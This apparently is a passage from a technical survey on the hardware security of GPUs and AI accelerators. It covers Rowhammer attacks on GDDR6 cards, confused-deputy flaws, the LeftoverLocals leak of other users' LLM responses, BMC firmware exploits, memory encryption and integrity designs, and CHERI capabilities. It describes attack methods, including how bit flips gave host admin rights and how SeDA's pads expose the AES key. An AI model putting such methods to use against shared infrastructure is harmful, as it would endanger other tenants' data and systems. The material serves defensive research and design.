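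When flips are that common, some fall in the same block of data. Across four card models, GPUThor found 387 blocks with two flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two blocks with three. ECC can mistake three flips for one, in which case the GPU "corrects" the data to another wrong value and keeps running. Double flips were exploitable too, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop work after it detects one. GPUThor used both kinds of error to gain administrator rights on the host, though the double flips worked only with the IOMMU off, while the triple flip worked with it on.

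The attack took about four days of preparation on a machine with a single user. Crashing the card is much easier. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card qualified for replacement as defective, so a dishonest customer could use Rowhammer to get a free GPU.

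### Which cards flip, and what NVIDIA can fix

GDDRHammer tested 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations, Ampere and the newer Ada, and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. GPUThor caused bit flips on all four of the Ampere workstation models in its main tests: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused none on several Ada cards, on an RTX 4090 with a different memory type (GDDR6X), or on an A30 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

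HBM matters most for large models, because data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use it. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, but did not conclude that HBM is immune. Earlier tests on HBM2 chips produced flips after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. HBM2e also corrects errors inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips from testers. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

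"No flips" means that the patterns tried so far have failed. On the A6000, the number of known bit flips rose 7,000-fold in 14 months because researchers got better at attacking it. It would be unwise to assume that better attacks won't also flip bits on HBM cards, although none of these studies has shown that they will.

NVIDIA has mainly advised users to turn ECC on. In 2025 the GPUHammer team agreed that this would stop their attack with reasonable overhead, and at the time it did. But many users have ECC off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers renting A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. When the team reported their attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. After GPUThor, NVIDIA planned a further notice for 25 August 2026.

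Software changes can still block the worst results. Lin and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA make the driver check every value it receives from the GPU and keep page tables in a different region of memory from users' data. Neither change would stop bit flips in a model's weights. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in the count of corrected errors, but GPUThor found that this counter largely stops working after a few thousand errors.

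Preventing the flips requires a design decision before the memory is manufactured. Memory that counts the activations of every row, instead of tracking only 16, would leave attackers no untracked rows to exploit. Designers have proposed this for DDR5, the current main memory of CPUs, but its overhead on GPUs is largely unexplored. Integrity checks on page tables, which a later section explains, would stop the GPU from using corrupted entries, though flips could still happen.

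### Accelerators as confused deputies

The confused deputy attacks in *Speed Kills*, which were feasible on six of the seven accelerators studied, needed no faulty memory. The idea behind them is older than machine learning accelerators. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, gives a definition with four conditions:

1. A user lacks a certain privilege.
2. Another program or device, the deputy, has it.
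3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy uses the privilege as a result.

The classic example is a Fortran compiler with permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user asks the compiler to save its debugging output and gives the name of a billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrites the billing file because it opens the file with its own authority when it should use the user's. The compiler was built to work this way, so the user doesn't need to break into it.

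An accelerator can be in the compiler's position, because it can reach memory that the application can't. This is safe only if the software in front of it catches every improper request. GPUBreach's final stage also meets the four conditions, with the GPU as the user and the driver as the deputy. The IOMMU stopped the GPU from writing to the kernel's private data, but the driver was allowed to write there and acted on a false message.

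The seven accelerators came from seven companies, so the six failures suggest a common design habit more than one company's mistake. The study's estimate of how many devices are affected is less certain because it covers far more hardware than anyone tested.

Vendors can add checks afterwards, but these slow things down and the patches are hard to distribute, as already described. As with NVDLA, it is better to address the problem earlier, when designers decide whether a request identifies its sender. If it does, the hardware could check the application's rights instead of the accelerator's. Capabilities, covered in a later section, go further by attaching the permission to the pointer.

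Designers can also look for confused deputies before manufacture. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) describes a test of Isadora, a tool that traces how information flows through a circuit. The test design had two controllers, each behind its own access control module, and three peripherals. The second module's rules did not allow it to write to the first peripheral, but Isadora found that data from the second module could reach that peripheral through the first module, which had permission.

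An engineer who checked each module against its own rules could have missed this problem, because it appeared only when the two modules worked together. The tool did not identify the exact path, so somebody would still have had to investigate, but that is much less work than updating millions of devices.

### Data left behind in local memory

GPUs have a small, fast on-chip memory, called *local memory* in the OpenCL programming interface, where a group of threads can keep the data it is working on. A correctly written program writes to this memory before reading it, so the old contents don't affect its results. On many GPUs, nothing cleared the memory between programs. Clearing it would have taken time without making any program more correct.

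*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one user of a shared GPU could read data another user had left in its local memory. In the tests, one program left recognisable values in local memory and a second program tried to read them. On a vulnerable GPU it succeeded, even though the two programs belonged to different processes. The leaked data was enough for an attacker to follow a language model's responses to someone else. The attacker needed only ordinary access to the GPU through an interface such as OpenCL.

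Reading memory before writing to it is *undefined behaviour* in OpenCL, which means the language doesn't specify what happens. The rule was meant to help programmers write correct programs, and it could not stop an attacker from breaking it to read another user's data.

The problem wasn't new. Sorensen and Khlaaf cite earlier academic work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between processes, through local memory and other routes, and even between virtualised environments. The January 2024 disclosure showed that many GPUs were still vulnerable and the leak now exposed people's conversations with language models.

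This should be among the easiest of these failures to fix after sale. A driver or firmware update can clear local memory before another process uses it, though this adds some work at each switch. The designers could instead have made clearing memory part of ending a job, as *Tessera* does with its zero-filling circuit.

### The controller that manages the server

An accelerator's security also depends on the server around it. Most data-centre servers contain a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators monitor the hardware, change its settings and install firmware remotely, even when the server is off. This is safe only if nobody else can control the BMC. An intruder who takes it over gets the same powers, which work below the level of the operating system.

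*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's own security researchers, reports 18 vulnerabilities in firmware used on these controllers in data centres, and nine working exploits. The researchers warn that a compromised controller could give an intruder hidden, lasting access to a whole fleet of machines.

Cloud providers often rent a whole GPU server to one customer and later to another. Eclypsium, a company that sells security monitoring for hardware and firmware, warns that if malicious firmware survives the handover, the next customer inherits it. The company cites a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware made by AMI, that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

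The login flaw and the exploits are evidence that attackers can get into BMCs. Attackers could plausibly then move from one customer to another, but Eclypsium states this risk only conditionally. It also says only that the MegaRAC firmware is "likely" in AI infrastructure worldwide. Eclypsium has a product to sell. Eclypsium (2025) announced in December that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme that helps start-ups grow, but membership doesn't show that NVIDIA has checked the company's claims.

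Firmware makers can patch BMC flaws, but an update may not remove an intruder who already controls the processor that installs updates. Secure boot from a root of trust outside the BMC's control would block altered firmware at the next restart. Attestation would let the provider check a server before renting it out again. These measures would not have prevented the login flaw, but they would make it harder for an intruder to keep access.

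### Which failures better design would have prevented

Only the bit flips come from the physics of memory. As manufacturers pack cells closer together, rows disturb each other more easily. According to figures cited by Hu and colleagues, a first flip took about 139,000 row activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power version. Accelerator designers can't reverse that trend, so they can only choose memory with stronger defences and limit the damage from a flipped bit.

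The designers could have limited the damage. They chose to store page tables among users' data, to let the driver use unchecked values, and to let a GPU keep running for 10 milliseconds after detecting corrupted memory. With different choices, attackers could still have used Rowhammer to crash a card or spoil a model, but taking over the host would have been much harder.

The confused deputies and the leftover data are entirely design failures. Both problems were known before these disclosures, so designers could have anticipated them. The BMC case is only partly a design failure. Large firmware will always contain bugs, and the main thing early design can do is stop an intruder from surviving a restart.

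Target row refresh complicates the case for building security into silicon. Its designers knew about Rowhammer and built a defence into the chip, but the defence could track only 16 rows, and nobody can raise that limit now. Counting activations for every row would remove the need to guess how many rows to track. The designers would still have to decide how many activations a row can safely take, and in CPU memory that number has been falling for years.

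## How can an accelerator protect the data it keeps in outside memory?

Error-correcting codes failed against GPUThor's Rowhammer attack because engineers designed them to catch accidental errors. Cryptographic memory protection also catches deliberate changes, because its checks depend on a secret key inside the chip. It combines encryption, authentication tags and version numbers that an attacker can't reset to earlier values.

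The designs in this section have similar threat models. They trust the inside of the accelerator chip but not the memory chips or the bus. They don't protect against attackers who measure the chip's power use or radiation. Encryption alone also doesn't hide which addresses the chip reads, a leak that a later section covers.

### Encrypting data with a keystream

Most designs use AES, a standard cipher that turns 16 bytes of input into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. The simplest method is to encrypt the data directly with AES, but then identical pieces of data produce identical ciphertext, which exposes patterns. The chip also can't start decrypting until the data arrives.

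*Counter-mode encryption* avoids both problems. The chip puts the data's address and version number through AES, and the result is a *pad*. A series of pads forms a keystream. The chip then combines the pad with the data using XOR (written ⊕), which flips a data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

pad = AES(K, A ‖ V)

C = P ⊕ pad

P = C ⊕ pad

K is the key, A the address, V the version number, P the readable data and C the ciphertext. The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. The same XOR encrypts and decrypts, because flipping a bit twice restores it. A 64-byte block, the usual unit, needs four pads, so the input to AES must also distinguish the block's four pieces.

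The pad doesn't depend on the data, so the chip can compute it while waiting for memory. *Tessera* reports measurements of AES and memory delays on three computers. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, a board for robots and other edge devices, AES took 16.8 nanoseconds and a memory access took 43.2. The paper estimates that decrypting the data only after it arrived would limit the board to 72% of its memory bandwidth, while counter mode would allow about 98.5%.

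Counter mode is safe only if the chip never uses the same pad twice. If it does, the pads cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Neural networks make this worse because their data contains many zeros. Encrypting zeros produces the pad, which an attacker can then use to decrypt everything else encrypted with it. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on designs that use one pad for a whole block. The attacker finds the most common piece of ciphertext in the block, guesses that it stands for zeros, and uses it as the pad to decrypt the rest. The version number prevents a similar problem over time by going up each time the chip writes to an address, so new data gets a new pad.

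### Detecting changes with authentication tags

Encryption doesn't stop tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of counter-mode ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted data. Someone who knows where a weight's top exponent bit is stored could repeat GPUHammer's damage without knowing the key.

An authentication tag reveals the change. The chip computes it with a second key, K′:

T = Tag(K′, C ‖ A ‖ V)

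The accelerator stores the tag with the data, recomputes it on every read, and stops if the result differs from the stored tag. An attacker without K′ has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing an 8-byte tag. Because the tag covers the address, the attacker also can't move a valid block and its tag to another address without being detected.

An 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic. With 512-byte blocks this falls to 1.6%, but the chip must fetch all 512 bytes to check any part of a block.

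Tags could also have stopped the Rowhammer attacks on page tables, including GPUThor's, because the GPU would have rejected the altered entries. Page tables take up little memory, so protecting them alone should have low overhead, though none of the designs below was tested this way.

### Replay, and why CPUs need a tree

An attacker can still save a block with its tag and version number, wait until the chip overwrites them, and put all three back. The old copy passes every check because the chip made it. Suppose an accelerator analyses two patients' scans in turn, using the same key and the same memory. An attacker who restored one layer's entire output from the first scan could make the chip give the second patient the first patient's result.

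To detect this *replay* attack, the chip needs a record of the latest version numbers that the attacker can't alter. There are too many version numbers to keep on the chip. A 16 GiB memory holds about 268 million blocks of 64 bytes. At 56 bits each, their version numbers take up 1.75 GiB, almost 80 times the 24 MB of on-chip memory in Google's first TPU.

Secure CPUs therefore keep the version numbers in outside memory and protect them with an *integrity tree*. *Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes a common kind in which each 64-byte node holds eight counters and a check value. The counters in the lowest nodes are the version numbers of data blocks. Each counter higher up is the version number of a node below it.

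Each level has an eighth as many nodes as the one below. Nine levels can cover only 8⁹, or 2²⁷, blocks, which is half of the 16 GiB, so the tree needs ten. The chip keeps only the top node, the root, in its own storage. An attacker who restores an old version number must also restore every node above it, including the root, which the attacker cannot reach.

In the worst case, reading one 64-byte block means fetching nine tree nodes of the same size, plus the tag. The chip can usually stop sooner, at a node it has already checked and kept in its cache. A write has to update the tree all the way to the root.

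In simulations by Lee, Na and colleagues, conventional protection with a tree increased running time by 67% on a CPU, 10% on a GPU and 21% on an NPU. Tags caused slightly less than half of the NPU's overhead, and encryption and the tree caused the rest. The CPU slowed down most because it mostly accessed scattered 64-byte blocks. Almost two-thirds of the NPU's requests belonged to 32 KB stretches that it read or wrote in one go, so neighbouring blocks could share the same tree nodes. Such overhead helps explain why some later CPU memory encryption omitted replay protection, a choice discussed in a later section.

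### Computing version numbers instead of storing them

When an accelerator runs a neural network, its memory writes are usually predictable, unlike a CPU's, because a compiler decides the order of tile transfers beforehand. The chip can therefore compute each version number when it needs it. Since it doesn't store version numbers, it doesn't need the tree that would protect them.

Weights are the simplest case. They don't change during inference, so their version number can stay at 1. Layer outputs are harder, because the chip may write a partial result to memory, read it back and add to it.

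Shrivastava and Sarangi, in *Securator*, worked out the pattern for many common schedules. Suppose a layer has two input channels, such as the red and green parts of an image, and produces three output tiles for each area of the image:

1. The chip loads a tile from the first channel, computes that channel's contribution to the three outputs, and writes them to memory as version 1.
2. It loads the matching tile from the second channel, reads the three partial outputs back, completes them, and writes them as version 2.
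3. It moves to the next area and starts again at version 1, at new addresses.

The version numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and the sequence repeats for each area. The general formula is

(1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ

where the exponents mean repetition. With four areas, η is 3, κ is 2 and ρ is 4. These three numbers replace a table of version numbers for the whole layer. The circuit that generates the sequence takes up about 1% of the area of Securator's added hardware.

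Version numbers restart at 1 with every run, so pads would repeat if the key stayed the same. Securator therefore creates a new key for each run. It also includes the layer and the block's position in the input to AES.

This method makes security depend on the schedule. In a CPU, hardware increments a stored counter at every write, but in an accelerator that computes its version numbers, a compiler bug or a malicious schedule could give two writes to the same address the same version. Both writes would then be encrypted with the same pad, which would expose data. The software that produces the schedule is therefore part of the trusted computing base, unless the hardware checks that version numbers never repeat.

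Computed version numbers also require predictable memory access, so Securator can't handle networks whose access pattern depends on the data. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that secure hardware should avoid such networks anyway, because the pattern would reveal something about the data.

### Six designs compared

Since about 2020, researchers have proposed several accelerators that use this idea. They differ mainly in where the version numbers come from and how many tags they need.

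| Design | Version numbers | Authentication tags | Relies on | Simulated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | On-chip counters for writes, host software for reads | One per block, in outside memory | A scheduler in a TEE on the host | 64% or 75% |
| TNPU | A table in the host's protected memory, with its own small tree | One per block, with an 8 KB on-chip cache | Protected software on the host | 27% |
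| MGX | Computed on the chip | One per block, in outside memory | A predictable schedule | 11% with 64-byte blocks, 3–4% with 512-byte blocks |
| Securator | Computed on the chip from three numbers | One per layer, on the chip | Each layer's output being read in full | 20.56% faster than TNPU |
| SeDA (2025) | None stored in outside memory | One per layer or per model | A new way of making pads | Under 1% |
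| Hardware-software co-design (2026) | None stored in outside memory | One per layer or per model | A variant of SeDA's pads | Negligible |

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents the last design. Each figure except Securator's compares a design with the same simulated accelerator without protection.

The figures for GuardNN, TNPU and MGX come from Shrivastava and Sarangi, who were proposing a competing design. GuardNN's figure is particularly unfair because they simulated it with 64-byte blocks, although its designers recommend 512-byte blocks. They argue that large blocks force the next layer to read data in an impractical order. They also give GuardNN's slowdown as 75% in one place and 64% in another.

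Figures from different simulators also aren't comparable. Conventional protection with a tree slowed the accelerator by 45% in Securator's simulations but by only 21% to 22% in SeDA's. Comparisons within one simulator are safer, and in those, TNPU removed about two-fifths of the conventional overhead and MGX removed half.

The SeDA simulations also show that block size matters as much as the tree. On the larger of the two simulated chips, the slowdown was 8.5% with the tree and 512-byte blocks, 10.9% with 64-byte blocks and no tree, and 4.3% with 512-byte blocks and no tree. A designer who can't make the schedule predictable can therefore still greatly reduce the slowdown by using larger blocks.

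The 2026 paper reports the same slowdowns for the older schemes that SeDA reported, on the same two simulated chips, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also reports the energy used for memory access, which rose by about 30% with conventional protection using 64-byte blocks, about 13% with MGX, and less than 1.6% with the new design.

### One tag for a whole layer

Securator, SeDA and the 2026 design have low overhead because they combine many tags into one. Securator computes a tag for each block as it passes and XORs it into a running total in an on-chip register. The designers use the following check:

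T(written) = T(read back in the same layer) ⊕ T(first read by the next layer)

In the earlier example, the chip reads version 1 of each output tile back within the layer, and the next layer reads version 2. Everything written is therefore counted once in the total for writes and once in the total for reads. If an attacker changes a block or substitutes an old one, the totals no longer match. The chip never has to fetch a tag from outside memory.

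This works only if the next layer reads every block. That is a reasonable assumption for the image networks that make up most of the tests, but many large language models use only some of their weights for each token. The accelerator could not check a single tag over all of a layer's weights without reading the unused ones too. A separate tag for each group of weights would probably solve this.

Checking a whole layer at once also delays detection, so the chip has already computed with the altered data by the time the check fails. With one tag for the entire model, an option in SeDA, the chip detects tampering only when inference ends. This delay is acceptable if the chip withholds its output until the check passes, but a self-driving car might have no time to recompute after a failed check.

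Another weakness of XOR is that the order of the blocks doesn't affect the total. If the tags cover only the contents, an attacker can swap two tiles without detection. Xuan and colleagues prevent this in SeDA by including each block's position in its tag. Securator's tags also include the position, so this attack shouldn't work against it either.

### A problem with SeDA's pads

SeDA is also designed to save silicon. An AES engine makes one pad at a time, so Securator uses four engines for each 64-byte block, while SeDA uses only one. AES works in rounds and derives a separate *round key* for each round from the main key. SeDA computes one pad for the block, then XORs it with a different round key to make the pad for each 16-byte piece.

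Each of these pads looks random on its own, but together they are not safe. If the first two pieces of a block are both zeros, the attacker can XOR their ciphertexts. The shared pad cancels out, leaving the XOR of two successive round keys:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = k₁ ⊕ k₂

With a 128-bit key, this is enough to recover the main key. A round key has four 32-bit words, and AES makes each of the last three by XORing the word before it with the matching word of the previous round key. The value k₁ ⊕ k₂ therefore contains the first three words of k₂. The attacker can calculate the fourth by reversing the step that made the first, and then work backwards from k₂ to the main key.

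The 2026 design uses randomly chosen combinations of round keys instead. A 128-bit key has only 1,024 combinations, so this probably slows the attack without making it impossible. Xuan and colleagues argue that XORing a random-looking value with a fixed unknown one gives another random-looking value, which is true of one pad but not of several pads made from the same value.

Chipmakers should therefore not rely on this saving in silicon. The low slowdown is more credible because it comes mainly from combining the tags, which a chip could do with ordinary AES engines.

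### When tiles and authentication blocks don't match

To check a tag, the chip needs the whole block that the tag covers. This is wasteful when one layer writes data in tiles of one shape and the next layer reads it in tiles of another. In their survey, Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an example from SecureLoop, a design tool that four of them created.

One layer writes data in blocks that are one row high and three columns wide, and each block gets its own tag. The next layer reads tiles of two rows by two columns. The top-left tile covers part of the first block in row 1 and part of the first block in row 2, so the chip has to fetch both blocks, reading six values to use four.

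The next tile to the right wastes more because it covers columns 3 and 4, which belong to different blocks. The chip has to read four blocks, or 12 values, to use four values. Reading two full rows of a six-column tensor this way means reading 24 values instead of 12, unless the chip has room to keep the extra values until it needs them.

Smaller authentication blocks reduce the amount of unneeded data the chip reads but require more tags. SecureLoop calculates the extra traffic for each possible block shape and searches for the best combination of blocks and tiles. This improved performance by up to 33% on the same accelerator. The fastest schedule for an unprotected chip may be a poor choice once the chip has to check tags.

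The 2026 design calculates the block size in each dimension directly, as the greatest common divisor of the sizes of the part where the two tile shapes overlap and the parts where they don't. In the example above, this gives blocks of a single value. Nothing is wasted, but every value needs a tag, so the method makes sense only if the chip then combines the tags.

Much of this saving comes from software, so a chipmaker could improve the schedule after manufacture, as long as the hardware lets software choose the block size.

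### Does this work at data-centre speed?

The SeDA and 2026 simulations modelled memory that moves 10 or 20 GB per second. A data-centre accelerator can be hundreds of times faster. According to figures in the 2026 paper by Xuan and colleagues, a fast AES engine encrypts 16 bytes per cycle and needs about 78,800 logic gates. At 1 GHz, it handles 16 GB/s. For a chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the calculation is

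8,000 GB/s ÷ 16 GB/s = 500 engines

These engines would need about 39 million gates. At the size *Tessera* gives for a gate in an older 28-nanometre process, they would cover roughly 16 square millimetres, which would fit on a large chip. Power is a bigger problem. At the 2026 paper's figure of 165 picojoules for each 16-byte piece, the engines would draw about 83 watts at full speed. *Tessera*'s lower energy estimate gives 32 watts. Newer manufacturing processes should reduce both figures, but computing the tags would use additional power.

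The tags also use bandwidth. At 8 TB/s, an 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block would add 1 TB/s of traffic, while a tag on every 512-byte block would add 125 GB/s. Combining tags by layer would avoid most of this. Lee and colleagues warn that enough engines to match fast memory would significantly increase area and energy use, and that memory keeps getting faster. Full protection at 8 TB/s looks possible, but none of these designs has been simulated near that speed.

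Designers can instead trust memory inside the accelerator's package, as some threat models for GPUs do, and leave out encryption, tags and version numbers for that memory. This is reasonable against a hostile cloud operator who controls the software, because the package exposes no memory bus to probe. It is weaker against a state that can open the package. It also would not protect against Rowhammer if anyone found a way to flip bits in a GPU's HBM.

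A designer could compromise by trusting the package to resist probes but still adding tags to small, critical structures such as page tables. Memory outside the package needs full protection, but it is usually slower and so easier to encrypt.

### Chips that share memory with the host

In phones and many other edge devices, the CPU and the NPU share memory. *Tessera* demonstrates the risk on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The attacker loaded three small models, looked up where their weights were in physical memory, and read the weights through a standard Linux interface. The attack needed administrator rights but no software flaw, and it recovered every byte.

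*Tessera*'s defence keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypts each 64-byte piece on its way into the NPU. It has no version numbers, because the weights don't change. The input to AES is

N ‖ ⌊A / 64⌋

where N is a number unique to the model and the second part counts 64-byte pieces of memory. The published formula needs a correction, because AES produces only 16 bytes at a time. The chip must also number the four parts of each piece, or some of them will share a pad.

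The paper projects that the NPU would keep 98.4% of its memory bandwidth. Nobody has made the chip, and the projection combines measured delays with a simple model that ignores competition for memory. The paper also compares *Tessera* with encryption that must fetch a whole 4 KB page to read a small tile, which would increase traffic up to 32-fold. This comparison is weak because CPU memory encryption generally decrypts much smaller blocks.

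The biggest gap in *Tessera* is the lack of authentication tags, which lets an attacker who can write to memory corrupt the weights without detection. *Tessera* calls fixing this its highest priority and suggests adding tags and an integrity tree. The tree may be unnecessary, because the weights never change and each model has its own key, so there is no older version to replay. The tags would still add 12.5% to memory traffic at 64 bytes each, reducing the projected 98.4% to about 87%.

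Protecting only the weights leaves out everything else in shared memory. CPU programs don't follow a known schedule, so computed version numbers can't protect their data. Lee, Na and colleagues keep the tree for all the processors that share the memory, but let one version number cover a block of 64 bytes, 512 bytes, 4 KB or 32 KB. Each step up in block size removes a level, so the ten-level tree in the earlier example has seven levels above a 32 KB block.

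The hardware sets the size based on which parts of memory the processors access together. Setting one size for each processor doesn't work well. In one NPU test, the best single size above 64 bytes made the program 13.6% slower than conventional protection, while choosing a size for each 512-byte region made it 15.6% faster. The hardware sometimes picks the wrong size and has to switch, which can require encrypting the data again.

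In simulations of a chip with a CPU, a GPU and two NPUs, this method cut running time by 14.2% compared with a conventional tree. Combining it with an earlier technique, which keeps the tops of frequently used branches on the chip, increased the reduction to 21.1%. Conventional protection had added about 34% to running time, so the remaining overhead would be roughly 15% for the new method alone and 6% for the combination. Both overheads are higher than the best results for NPUs alone, but the method protects all the programs on the chip.

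### Cheaper methods with weaker guarantees

Some designers encrypt only a few important weights. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes several such schemes, which aim to stop a thief from assembling a model that works as well as the original. The other weights and all intermediate results stay readable. A thief might also repair the model by retraining the missing weights, which would be much cheaper than training a new one.

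Another approach is to shuffle the rows and columns of the weights and keep the order secret. This has low overhead, but it doesn't hide the user's data or detect tampering.

Checksums can replace authentication tags with less overhead. One scheme stores the sum of each row of weights. Another uses the last bit of each weight as a *parity* bit, which shows whether the number of 1s in the other bits is odd or even. The parity scheme needs no extra memory and hardly affects accuracy. It catches a single flipped bit, but an attacker can avoid detection by flipping two bits in the same weight, one of which may be the parity bit.

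Encrypting the weights together with their parity bits makes forgery harder, but only if the cipher scrambles a whole block of data when one bit changes. Counter mode doesn't, so flipping two bits in the ciphertext flips just two bits in the weight, and the parity still matches.

Parity is also less attractive for newer models that store weights in fewer bits. One parity bit adds about 3% to a 32-bit weight but 25% to a 4-bit weight, twice the 12.5% that an 8-byte authentication tag adds to a 64-byte block.

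## Can pointers with built-in limits make accelerators memory-safe?

Encryption and authentication tags protect data once it leaves the chip. They don't stop a program on the chip from reading memory it shouldn't, because the chip decrypts the data for any program that can reach the address. A program can leak data this way by mistakenly reading just one element past the end of an array.

*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a few lines of CUDA. The program stores the value da1a in a variable called `data` and the value c0de in a variable called `secret`. It then makes a pointer, `ptr`, to `data` and prints `ptr[1]`, which is just past the end of `data`. The GPU reads the next four bytes of memory, which hold `secret`, and prints c0de.

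The GPU reports no error because an ordinary pointer is only an address. CUDA and OpenCL build on C and C++, which don't check whether an address still lies inside the variable the programmer meant. Reading or writing outside the right piece of memory is a *spatial* error, and using memory after the program has freed it is a *temporal* error, often called *use-after-free*. Naylor and colleagues cite studies that attribute about 70% of the security vulnerabilities in major software projects to these two types of error.

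Most of that evidence comes from CPU software, but GPU programs have the same bugs. One search of 175 programs from standard GPU benchmark suites found 13 buffer overflows. Researchers have shown that an overflow on a GPU can let an attacker run any code they choose. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that used an overflow to make a model less accurate. The possible damage is also growing. For example, NVIDIA's nvc++ compiler lets GPU code use the memory of the CPU program that launched it.

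### What a capability contains

CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, extends a processor's instruction set so that capabilities replace ordinary pointers. On a 32-bit processor, a capability has 65 bits:

- The *address* takes 32 bits, as in an ordinary pointer.
- The *bounds* take 15 bits and give the start and end of the memory that the program may access through this pointer. Written out in full they would need 65 bits, so CHERI stores them relative to the address in a format similar to floating point. Large values lose some precision, so software has to pad some large arrays.
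- The *permissions*, together with a few other fields, take 17 bits. They determine whether the program may read, write or execute the memory.
- The *validity bit* shows whether the other 64 bits are a real capability or just data. CHERI's designers call it a tag, but it has nothing to do with the authentication tags of the last section.

On a 64-bit processor, a capability has 128 bits plus the validity bit.

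A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. The processor starts with a capability for all of memory, and the operating system controls that capability. Every other capability descends from it, so a program can reach only the memory covered by the capabilities it received and by any capabilities it finds in that memory.

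The validity bit stops a program from getting around this rule by writing the right 64 bits. Ordinary instructions can write any bit pattern, but doing so clears the validity bit, and the hardware won't use the result as a pointer. For capabilities in main memory, the chip keeps the validity bits in a reserved region that software can't address. Most blocks of memory contain no capabilities, so a small cache lets the chip look up these bits with almost no overhead.

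Suppose `data` occupies the four bytes from address 1000 to 1003, and `secret` starts at 1004. When the program makes its pointer, the compiler adds an instruction that narrows the bounds to those four bytes. The expression `ptr[1]` then adds 4 to the address. CHERI allows this step, because C programmers often let a pointer run past the end of an array without using it. The check comes when the program tries to read w bytes at address a:

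base ≤ a and a + w ≤ top

Here the base is 1000, the top is 1004, a is 1004 and w is 4. The read would end at 1008, so the hardware raises an exception and the secret stays unread. The programmer only had to recompile the code, not change it.

CHERI's guarantee applies to what software does through the processor's instructions. It doesn't cover Rowhammer, which could in principle change the bounds of a capability in memory without clearing its validity bit. Authentication tags would detect that change, so they complement CHERI.

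Bounds also don't erase old data, so a program that receives a valid capability for a piece of on-chip memory can read whatever the last program left there, as in LeftoverLocals, unless something clears it first.

### Making room for capabilities in a GPU

CHERI was well established on CPUs when Naylor and colleagues tried it on a GPU. The obvious obstacle was the *register file*, the fast memory that holds the values each thread is working on. NVIDIA's GA100 chip can have over 250,000 threads in progress at once, each with its own registers. A typical register file takes about 256 KB per multiprocessor, compared with 64 KB each for the shared memory and the first-level cache. CHERI adds 33 bits to every 32-bit register, an overhead of 103%. The designers of GPUShield, an earlier protection scheme, had rejected larger registers for this reason.

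The solution is to store the bounds and permissions once per *warp*, a group of usually 32 threads that carry out the same instruction together on different data. When the threads in a warp read an array, each has its own address, but all the addresses belong to the same array and so have the same bounds and permissions.

Naylor and colleagues added this to SIMTight, an open-source research GPU that already compressed its registers. They stored addresses and capability metadata (the bounds, permissions and validity bit) separately in compressed form, so the metadata can shrink even when the addresses follow no pattern. If the threads in a warp hold different metadata, the GPU moves the full set to a shared pool, or to main memory if the pool is full. Another refinement handles registers that hold a capability for some threads and an ordinary number for others.

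Only one of 14 test programs ever needed the pool for metadata. In that program, the compiler had replaced a choice between two calculations with a choice between two pointers, so threads in the same warp pointed into different arrays. A GPU compiler could leave out that optimisation.

The register storage overhead fell to 14%. Naylor and colleagues predicted it could fall further, to 7%, because no test program used more than half of its registers for capabilities and a compiler could enforce that limit. They did not build that version.

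They also saved logic by looking at which CHERI instructions the programs used. Checking an access against the bounds happens constantly but needs little circuitry. Setting new bounds needs over ten times as much but is rare, so all 32 lanes of the multiprocessor can share one circuit for it. This cut the added logic by 44%, to slightly more than the size of one extra multiplier per lane. In the team's synthesis results, the remaining added logic still makes the multiprocessor's logic about 18% larger. They expect a smaller percentage increase in a commercial GPU, which has more circuitry of other kinds.

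The test programs ran 1.6% slower on average, and none needed source code changes. CHERI usually slows CPUs more than this, but GPU programs store fewer pointers in memory, so doubling the size of each pointer adds little traffic.

For comparison, the team rewrote the same programs in Rust, a language that prevents memory errors partly by checking array bounds in software. The Rust versions were 46% slower on average, and the bounds checks alone accounted for 34%. A compiler can often prove a check unnecessary and remove it, but in CUDA-style code each thread computes its array index from its own number, and the compiler can't infer the array's length from that.

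Safe languages aren't always slow on GPUs. Naylor and colleagues also cite Futhark, in which programmers describe operations on whole arrays and bounds checks add about 6% overhead. But moving to such a language means rewriting existing software, while CHERI only requires recompiling it.

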